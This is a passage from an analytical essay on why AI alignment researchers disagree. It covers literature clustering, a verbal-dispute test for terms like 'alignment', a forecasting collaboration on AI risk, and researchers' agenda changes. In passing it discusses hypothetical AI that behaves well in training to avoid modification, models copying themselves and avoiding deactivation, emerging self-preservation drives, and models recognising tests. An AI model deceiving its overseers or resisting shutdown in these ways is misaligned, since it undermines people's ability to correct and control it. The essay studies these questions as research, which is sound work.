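Shimi had guessed a post's school from its author's name. SPECTER received no author names, yet different people dominated different clusters. The five most prolific authors in alignment foundations wrote up to 444 of its texts, or 45%, while nobody wrote more than 20 of the 593 on tool alignment. When a few people write much of a cluster, their personal vocabulary can be mistaken for a school's.

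Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. This could be because venues create schools, or because people chose a subject first and then a suitable place to publish. The boundary between forum and arXiv work wasn't sharp. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers on arXiv from other papers that those papers cited. Given one of each, it would rank the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. It also classified forum posts as alignment research, although its training data included none.

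When the researchers ran the classifier on arXiv's AI section, it identified 4,621 more papers, over six times the number on their original list. Many may be false positives, but the balance between posts and papers on the map probably still depended heavily on the bibliographies the researchers started from. However, the clusters stayed in place when the researchers added the new papers.

A map like this can show which texts share a subject and vocabulary and who writes them, but not whether their authors share commitments. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar texts may come from different methods and agendas. For example, two posts that disagree about whether we can learn anything about superintelligence from testing today's models would use nearly the same words and probably land in the same cluster.

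Style could also separate texts that make the same claim. Comparing the forum post and paper versions of the same work would measure this effect. If the two versions were as far apart as clusters usually are, the map would mostly reflect style.

### Newer maps

Later maps depend just as much on what their makers collect. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed papers and groups terms that occur together in their titles and abstracts. Its four clusters concern people and society, the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, learning methods such as neural networks, and cybersecurity. None corresponds to alignment foundations, the largest cluster in 2022.

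*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. It adds preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers because new safety work often appears as preprints and blog posts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzes co-authorship at 12 conferences instead of the text of papers, and finds that about 83% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics.

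The 2025 Shallow Review is a more useful map of alignment's own agendas because it covers both posts and papers. The reviewers tried automatic clustering and asked an AI to revise their categories, but neither worked well, so they sorted the material largely by hand. They replaced the previous year's main division, between control and understanding, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. Shallow Review attributes the changes to shifts in the field, but the two sets of categories alone don't show how much of the difference came from the research and how much from the reviewers.

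To find a paper's commitments, someone has to read it and identify what it assumes. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this for 94 papers that cite at least one of four influential works on training models from human preferences. Two annotators read each paper and answered questions such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as measurable.

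Annotating papers' assumptions is closer to what a comparison of schools needs, but it is hard to do reliably. The paper reports average agreement between annotators of around 85%, yet the 15 rates it lists average only 70%. The annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing.

### Banning the contested word

If venues have given researchers different words for the same beliefs, some of their disputes should disappear when those words are translated. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to check this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it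 means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Making this distinction resolves the dispute.

Chalmers's test has three steps:

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth or falsehood would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was probably about the word.

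Nobody has to define the banned word, which helps with Kuhn's worry that definitions alone don't let rival groups understand each other. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and factual for another, depending on what else they agree about. Chalmers allows an exception for words that express concepts so basic that people can't state their disagreement without them. If a language's only moral term were "good", for example, banning it could prevent people from expressing a real moral disagreement.

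### "Alignment" in two senses

If a restaurant owner asks a language model to write fake customer reviews and the model refuses, one researcher might call the model misaligned because it didn't do what the user intended. Another might call it aligned because it acted on good values. Chalmers suggests numbering the meanings in a case like this. A system is aligned₁ if it does what its user intends and aligned₂ if it acts on good values. Both researchers can accept that, in refusing, the model was aligned₂ but not aligned₁, and that it was right to refuse, which settles their dispute about this model.

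Some authors already distinguish a group's stated preferences from human values in general. OpenAI researchers, in a passage quoted by Smart and colleagues, explain that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general. But 79% of the 94 papers neither define nor describe values, and many use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably.

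Under the ban, people can still disagree about values, such as which aim developers should choose when the user's intention and good values conflict. They can also disagree about largely factual questions, such as whether developers could correct a powerful system after giving it the wrong values.

Researchers also disagree about the order of work. Another paper in the sample assumes that a superhuman AI researcher can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe before the hard philosophical questions about human values are settled. A sceptic can deny this without using the word "alignment", so the disagreement doesn't depend on that term.

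Banning the word "values" as well exposes another disagreement. Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the papers treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Without the word, a claim that training has aligned a model with human values might become a claim that raters chose its answers more often than another model's. A critic could accept this and still deny that choices between two answers show what the raters care about. This disagreement is about which concepts describe the problem, so it is a difference in foundations.

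The test fails if the researchers disagree about whether the refusal was good. They may be unable to express that disagreement without the words "good", "right" and "ought", even though it would still exist.

Chalmers adds that a verbal question can have practical consequences, as when people argue over what counts as torture. The meaning of "aligned" may be such a question. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that its training method makes them value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. A buyer makes a real mistake by thinking a product is aligned₂ when the evidence supports only aligned₁.

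The two senses don't match the boundaries between schools. The papers Smart and colleagues examined all draw on the same few works about human preferences, and the confusion is widespread among them.

### "Inner misalignment" and "goal misgeneralisation"

Forum writers and machine-learning authors often use different terms for a system that learns the wrong goal. In a standard example, an agent is trained to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When experimenters move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand end. A machine-learning paper would call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. A forum writer might call it inner misalignment, meaning that the agent's learned goal differs from the one that training rewarded.

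Without using either term, or the word "goal", the two writers can agree about what earned a reward in training, how the agent behaved then, and how it behaves now. They may also agree that it has only learned to run to the right. Some people reserve "inner misalignment" for systems that search for ways to achieve their own aims, and a habit of running to the right needn't involve any search. Whether the term fits this agent therefore depends on how the writers define it.

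More capable systems leave more to argue about. Each of these sentences avoids the banned words:

- The network contains a process that compares possible plans and picks one by a fixed standard.
- If the system could tell that it was in training, it would behave well so that its developers left it unchanged.
- More training of the same kind makes both of these more likely.

People who warn of inner misalignment in future systems often believe all three claims, but someone who writes about goal misgeneralisation may believe none of them, because the term covers any system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong thing. Researchers can investigate all three by examining networks and testing deliberately misaligned models, so this part of the dispute is mainly empirical. It becomes a dispute about standards of evidence if one side would infer a hidden search from behaviour alone and the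 other wouldn't.

Sometimes two names refer to the same thing. The forum's "Cartesian frames" describe mathematically how an agent and its environment jointly determine what happens. A commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* notes that academics study them under the name "Chu spaces". The forum's theorists and those academics could use each other's theorems, but only if they knew they were studying the same objects.

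### Credit for finding fault

Another commenter on the same post says that researchers in a field without a paradigm can either criticize somebody else's framework or find a useful new one and write about that. The commenter thinks that MIRI-style theoretical research on the forum is almost all criticism, because social-media dynamics reward criticism much more, and has found this much less true of academic papers. The commenter compares the forum's discussion to crabs in a bucket, and prefers to publish on arXiv and copy the work to the forum afterwards.

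If this is right, the forum makes researchers look further apart than they are. Two researchers might agree on 90 questions out of 100. If they write about five of their ten disagreements and only five of their 90 agreements, someone who knew them only from their posts would think they disagreed on half of the questions.

However, the comment is one person's impression, and that person preferred another venue. Kuhn's early opticians also spent much of their effort addressing rival schools, and they had no upvotes to encourage them, so the criticism may come from the state of the field rather than the venue. Some forum posts also record agreement, such as Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, which includes a long list of points on which they agree. The 2025 Shallow Review looked for critiques of each agenda and found technical ones "somewhat rare", though it says it probably missed many.

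Much of this faultfinding also takes place inside a single school. A third commenter says that most people doing research in MIRI's style think most of the others in that school have the wrong approach. Such criticism would make the school look more divided than it is, but it wouldn't separate the school as a whole from the experimenters.

### When a format takes a side

Translating between writing styles can't remove every difference between venues, because requiring experiments sets a standard for what counts as evidence. Machine-learning conferences also accept proofs, so a theorist with a new regret bound can publish there. Publishing there is much harder for a researcher whose contribution is a thought experiment or an argument that everyone is using the wrong concepts. Steinhardt's "Philosophy" approach relies on both kinds of contribution.

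The commenter who described the disagreements within MIRI's style of research uses this to defend the forum. The commenter thinks theorists have no shared standards for judging their work and would probably get them wrong if they simply picked some. Any credibility from making the work look like a paper would "likely be fake". Someone who thinks this publishes on the forum because of a belief about the state of the subject, so the difference in foundations causes the difference in venue.

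Researchers who publish in several venues provide some support for this order of events. Steinhardt and Hubinger are among the most prolific authors in the tool-alignment cluster, where most texts are arXiv papers. Both have also written informal essays that take speculative arguments about future AI seriously. The essays let them discuss questions that a conference paper would leave out, but their beliefs don't seem to change with the format.

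Established researchers can choose a venue that fits their views, but students often have to learn what a venue accepts before they have views of their own. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* describes a clear route into machine-learning safety through a master's degree and a doctorate, with scholarships and good teaching materials, but no comparable route into theory. A student who takes the machine-learning route will practise choosing questions that an experiment or a proof can answer.

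The same preference affects what later readers can find. The 2025 Shallow Review tried to include early work that is still hard to explain, but acknowledges that it mostly captured problems on which somebody could already write a paper. A newcomer who relies on such a catalogue may conclude that these are the only problems, without having heard the argument for ignoring the rest.

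## Whether stated cruxes explain the gap in beliefs

If people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different things to happen, they should be able to name observations that would bring their views closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two opposed groups to do this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change each side's mind. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

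One group worried that AI might destroy humanity this century, and the other thought this very unlikely. Most alignment researchers would probably belong to the worried group whatever their school, so the results apply to disputes between schools only by analogy. But they show how much of a large disagreement about AI the two groups could trace to predictions for the next few years.

### Eight weeks of argument

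The project followed a forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert there gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a generalist with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk.

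For the new project, the institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's views.

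The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

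After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. The medians converged slightly, but the debate may not have been the cause. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group summarised its opponents' case much as the opponents did. The task resembles Kuhn's advice to predict what the other side would say, although summarising familiar arguments is easier than predicting an answer about a new case.

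The definition of catastrophe explains somewhat more of the gap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is still a large disagreement, but the ratio of 32 is smaller than the ratio of 250 for existential catastrophe at the start.

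### What one crux is worth

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. They chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used those answers to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen.

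One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

To measure how far an answer would bring the groups together, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and ranked the 121 pairs by the share of their disagreement that the answer would remove. The median pair was a sceptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

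| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the calculation needs a compromise. The researchers converted each probability to odds and took the geometric mean:

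√(15/85 × 31.5/68.5) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%

The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

By this simple average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one point. The published figures are slightly different: 21.5 points, a reduction of 5.35%. This is because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. The scale adds up what each person would gain, in a standard forecasting score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For risks *a* and *b*, that comes to:

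disagreement = (*a* − *b*) × ln[*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*(1 − *a*)]

Blake and Yael start at 1.135 on this scale and would expect to be at 1.074 once they knew the answer, a fall of about 5.35%. Reducing 22.7 points by the same percentage gives 21.5.

If METR found the abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change, so the gap between them would grow. The gap is still expected to narrow, because METR is more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael less worried and bring Yael closer to Blake.

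Yael doesn't expect to become less worried on average. Her two possible forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5% chance of a "yes", average 22.9%, which is her current forecast. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than she does, which gives the reassuring answer more weight. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer, however important the event.

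A near-perfect crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice putting it at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

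Blake and Yael fail the conditional-agreement test, which Alice and Bob would pass. Even if Blake and Yael both knew that METR had found the abilities, one would put the risk at 0.22% and the other at 30.5%.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

The figure of about 5% applies to one question and the middle pair of participants. For another pair, Flint and Riley, the answer to the METR question would remove about 23% of the disagreement, because Flint gave a "yes" a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. Nobody asked participants what they would believe if several of the events happened together, so the combined effect of all the cruxes could be much larger than 5%.

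The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect their forecasts to change. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because their average future forecast would then exceed 0.1%. They can still expect little change overall but change their forecast a lot if something surprising happens. The median sceptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of a "yes", but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if the answer were "yes".

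Participants may also be wrong about what would change their minds, so the cruxes they name in advance are hypotheses. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their estimates of the risk during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Participants also estimated what the risk would be if AIs killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

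Most of these hypotheses can't be tested against events yet, because nearly all the questions have deadlines in 2030. A "no" on the METR question would narrow the gap as expected, but the question can't resolve that way before the end of that year. It could resolve "yes" sooner, but only if METR or a similar group concluded that leading models had all three abilities. An incident in which a model showed one of them wouldn't be enough.

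### Accepting different kinds of evidence

The two groups shared no top cruxes except questions about whether their own peers would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether AI would swing an election by its own choice, or whether a developer would have to shut down an expensive system that had sought power. They also cared about progress in technologies capable of killing everyone, because many thought extinction would be hard to cause. Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment.

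One of these was whether there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030 that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. The median forecast in both groups was 5%. If it happened, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

In that case, the groups agree on how likely the event is but disagree on what it would mean. That fits a difference in standards of evidence, since sceptics generally distrusted untested theoretical arguments. But a sceptic might also ignore the solution for a factual reason, because they expect even a misaligned AI to leave people alive. The concerned side would also have chosen the panel that decided whether the solution counted, which gave sceptics another reason to discount it.

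Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics thought the world is usually too complex to predict with such arguments, and that large changes usually take a long time. The groups also chose different historical comparisons. Sceptics noted that people had survived many earlier technologies and scares, while concerned participants pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

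Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two sides structure their calculations. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive, and each side multiplies the probabilities on its list. Suppose each list has four items, and each item has a 50% chance given the ones before it. The sceptic's risk of extinction is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For the concerned participant, 6% is the chance of survival, so the risk is about 94%. Both would accept the arithmetic. They disagree about which outcome will happen unless something prevents it, and each side has settled on its answer before estimating any of the steps.

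Alignment researchers such as Wentworth and Leike also disagree about how far to trust an argument that nobody can test yet. The study found that the concerned group, which included safety researchers of any kind, trusted long arguments more than superforecasters did. But this doesn't show whether theorists trust them more than experimenters do.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups agreed much more closely when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included less extreme harms. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that by 3023 AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median sceptic gave 30%.

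| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

This could suggest that the groups mostly disagree about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups agreed about an earlier milestone. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

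Sceptics explained the long delay by saying that some important tasks would keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. The median in the concerned group was 4%. People with "short timelines" can therefore give the same date for human-level AI but disagree about what will follow.

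The two sets of questions differed in the harms they covered as well as the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over a thousand years. Measured by these ratios, widening the definition accounts for most of the narrowing. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the wider definition and then fell to 10 over the longer period, which makes the longer period look more important. The similar totals may also include different harms. For example, sceptics thought it more likely than concerned participants did that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being before 2100.

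Nobody has shown that people can forecast such distant events. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Many of the participants also stressed how uncertain they were.

### When trusted colleagues change their minds

Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If by 2030 the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk had reached 5%, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) said they had halved their own estimates.

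Rosenberg and colleagues compared each question with a crystal ball that revealed for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The sceptics' question was worth 1.15% as much as the crystal ball, and the concerned group's was worth 2.43%, so they were highly informative only compared with the other questions. Each group gave even less weight to a change of mind on the other side. A change of mind among superforecasters was worth 0.43% to the concerned group, and one among alignment researchers was worth nothing to the median sceptic.

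Rosenberg and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is social pressure to defer to social or intellectual peers. The other is that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen new evidence that would convince you too. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but left it to later work to distinguish between them.

An experiment could test whether people change their minds because they are borrowing information from their peers or because they are under social pressure. Researchers could show some participants the evidence that had changed their peers' minds, without saying that anyone had changed their mind, and tell others only about the change. People who are borrowing information should respond to the evidence on its own, while people under social pressure should respond mainly to the news about their peers.

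Even if borrowed information fully explains the gap in beliefs, people still have to decide whose judgement is informative. A sceptic called Gus said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and doubted that their change of mind should affect his own view. Such distrust could begin with a real difference in standards and then keep the groups apart, because each would ignore evidence that came through the other. It could also result from selection or influence, if people came to trust the colleagues they happened to work with.

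Learning whether five alignment researchers had become much less worried would be expected to widen the gap between the groups. For Riley and Claire, the middle pair on this question, disagreement would grow by about 10%. The most likely outcome was that the researchers would not become much less worried. In that case, Riley would raise the risk estimate from 30% to 33.8%, while Claire's would stay at 0.0000001%.

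The five names came from more than one part of the field. Soares works at MIRI, for example, and Shah co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety agenda. The concerned participants evidently took the five's views seriously, which suggests that schools may trust each other more than they trust outsiders. But three of the five would have been enough, so the answers don't show how much any one person's view mattered. A better test of trust between schools would be to ask an experimenter whether they would reconsider if only Soares changed his mind.

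### Clusters of belief

By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a larger sample of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found two clusters of correlated beliefs. People who hold the first set see AI as a controllable tool. They think it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off if it behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who hold the second set see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

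Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

The table gives each group's average agreement with five of the nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

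| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

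Safety researchers were more likely than the others to expect existing methods to lead to AGI, which fits the idea that forecasts affect who worries about AI. The two groups differed much less on whether AIs will develop drives of their own. They disagreed most sharply on whether people could still stop such a system and whether people exaggerate the danger.

These averages are fragile. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, perhaps those with the strongest opinions. Only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be about ten people. Their average for every statement is a multiple of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them answered this part of the survey. With seven people, one person choosing 3 instead of 4 would have lowered the average by 0.14. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which makes them a poor sample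 of alignment's schools.

The survey also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it. In a table in the paper, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% must have known at least a little about it, so the two figures cannot both be right.

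Field found that the least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, and suggests starting by explaining the concepts clearly. But worry may lead to familiarity, since people who already take the risk seriously have more reason to read about it. The adversarial collaboration also gives reason to doubt that explanation would change beliefs much. Its sceptics could describe instrumental convergence and had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

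### Sorting the premises

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD published in December 2025, compares arguments instead of forecasts. It uses several language models to break down debates about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, and sorts the premises into four types:

- definitional premises, about what words mean
- factual premises, about what is the case
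- causal premises, about what leads to what
- moral premises, about what is good or right

The paper traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises about complex systems, roughly whether a system's behaviour follows from what its designers intended or emerges in ways they did not plan. It finds little disagreement about moral values. The adversarial collaboration is consistent with this, as several sceptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe far too high.

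A causal premise can be an ordinary empirical claim. For example, researchers can test whether a particular training method produces goals its designers didn't intend. A general belief that complex systems escape their designers' control is harder to test, because people can cite financial crises as evidence for it and aircraft that work as designed as evidence against it. That belief could work as a foundational commitment even though it is a claim about causes.

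The four types of premise (definitions, facts about AI, causes and moral values) also leave out standards of evidence. Suppose two guests agree that a chain of reasoning leads to catastrophe, but only one thinks such reasoning is a good guide to the future. A method that sorts premises into these four types would either miss their disagreement or misclassify it. The finding that causal premises matter most is therefore compatible with the worldview differences that Rosenberg and colleagues describe.

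The podcast's guests also disagree about whether there is a serious danger. Alignment researchers who accept the danger may still differ in their values, for example over whether a safeguard has to work in the worst case. A debate between "doomers" and "boomers" would rarely get to that question.

### Disagreement among the worried

The concerned participants also disagreed with one another, and their disagreements are closer to those between schools of alignment. If METR found that models could copy themselves and avoid deactivation, some would become more worried because powerful AI would seem nearer. Others would become less worried because the finding would show that testing was good enough to catch the danger in time. One thought the two effects might cancel out.

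The concerned participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply. Their median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Six of the 11 said such growth would make them less worried about catastrophe, mostly because it would suggest that people could control very capable AI, and five said it would make them more worried. So two concerned participants could give the same growth forecast and draw opposite conclusions from it.

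Some of this disagreement may be empirical, because participants were imagining different events. Someone who pictures METR catching a clumsy attempt at self-copying in a laboratory should react differently from someone who pictures a capable system spreading across the internet. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations about AI probably affected how they interpreted the questions. Describing the event more precisely might remove part of the disagreement.

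The published results use pseudonyms and don't record anyone's school, but the same method could compare schools directly. It would need a different main question, because people who agree that disaster is likely, such as Byrnes and Yudkowsky, can still disagree about what to do. A better question would be whether an alignment method that works on AI as capable as people will also work on far more capable AI.

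The researchers could then compare pairs from different schools with pairs from the same school. If a theorist and an experimenter disagreed no more than two theorists usually do, knowing someone's school would tell us little about their beliefs. If they disagreed much more, the researchers could use the cruxes to measure how much of the extra disagreement came from forecasts. Seven safety researchers in a general survey are too few for this comparison. It would be possible with a survey of alignment researchers that recorded each person's agenda and asked what they would work on if a disputed forecast came true.

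## What happened when researchers moved and when evidence arrived

If employers create the schools, researchers should change their work when they change employers. If the schools come from different forecasts, new evidence should change the work. Differences in foundations should mostly persist through both a change of employer and new evidence. Several researchers and one organisation have publicly explained why they changed jobs or plans, and their explanations allow a rough check of these predictions.

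### Changes of employer and agenda

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that safety had come second to products, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same programme, including research on how weak supervisors can train stronger models, which his OpenAI team had also studied.

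Leike lost confidence in his employer before he moved, and his view of alignment seems to have changed little. That counts against the idea that researchers get their agendas from their employers. But both companies sell language models and employ people to experiment on them, so his move was a weak test of that idea.

Paul Christiano, whose moves were larger, ran a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. He left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he at first worked alone on theory. He said he was optimistic that theory would produce big improvements within a few years and that leading laboratories would adopt them. Nobody hired him to do theory, so he chose his method before the new organisation existed. The centre later added a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, which became METR. In 2024 Christiano went to the US government's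 AI Safety Institute to lead its work on AI safety, which included testing models for abilities that threaten national security. The government job determined much of what he worked on, although he had already helped to start similar tests.

Alex Turner first became known for theorems showing that, in many environments, gaining power is the best strategy for most possible goals. By 2022 he was arguing that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal, which would make theorems about perfect reward-maximisers a poor guide to trained systems. His methods changed next, and in 2023, before he joined Google DeepMind, he and his collaborators were changing language models' behaviour by altering their internal activity.

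MIRI changed its work on its own initiative. In late 2020 it reported that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments and the public had become more willing to listen.

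MIRI lost hope in its own research but kept its idea of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that the first attempt to align a sufficiently powerful AI has to work. If the schools differ in their foundations, we would expect this pattern, in which researchers change topics but keep their concepts. Evidence also mattered, because MIRI gave up a programme after seeing its results. But experimenters who watched machine learning develop over the same years mostly did more experiments.

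### New methods under the same employer

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out the full algorithm that a model's internal computations carry out. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had shifted over the past year to problems that bear directly on making AGI safe. It now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal.

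The team stayed with the same employer, so a change of job can't explain the new agenda. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in the podcast *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. He added that the field had already produced things useful for safety and could produce more if it gave up on complete understanding.

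Some of the evidence that Nanda (2025) cites in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* came from a competitor, Anthropic. In Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet recognises that it is in a test, simple "steering", which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked better than more complex methods. Results from one company can evidently change what researchers at another do.

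The team's standards changed along with its forecast. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only after those have failed. They still allow curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check its findings. Wentworth rejects steady improvement against a proxy measure, whereas this team adopted such measures after years of more ambitious work. A standard of evidence can therefore change with experience, so the line between foundations and empirical beliefs is less sharp than it looks.

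A commenter on the team's post drew a different lesson, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially before inventing them. Someone with this view can accept that full reverse-engineering has gone slowly and still object to judging it by proxy tasks.

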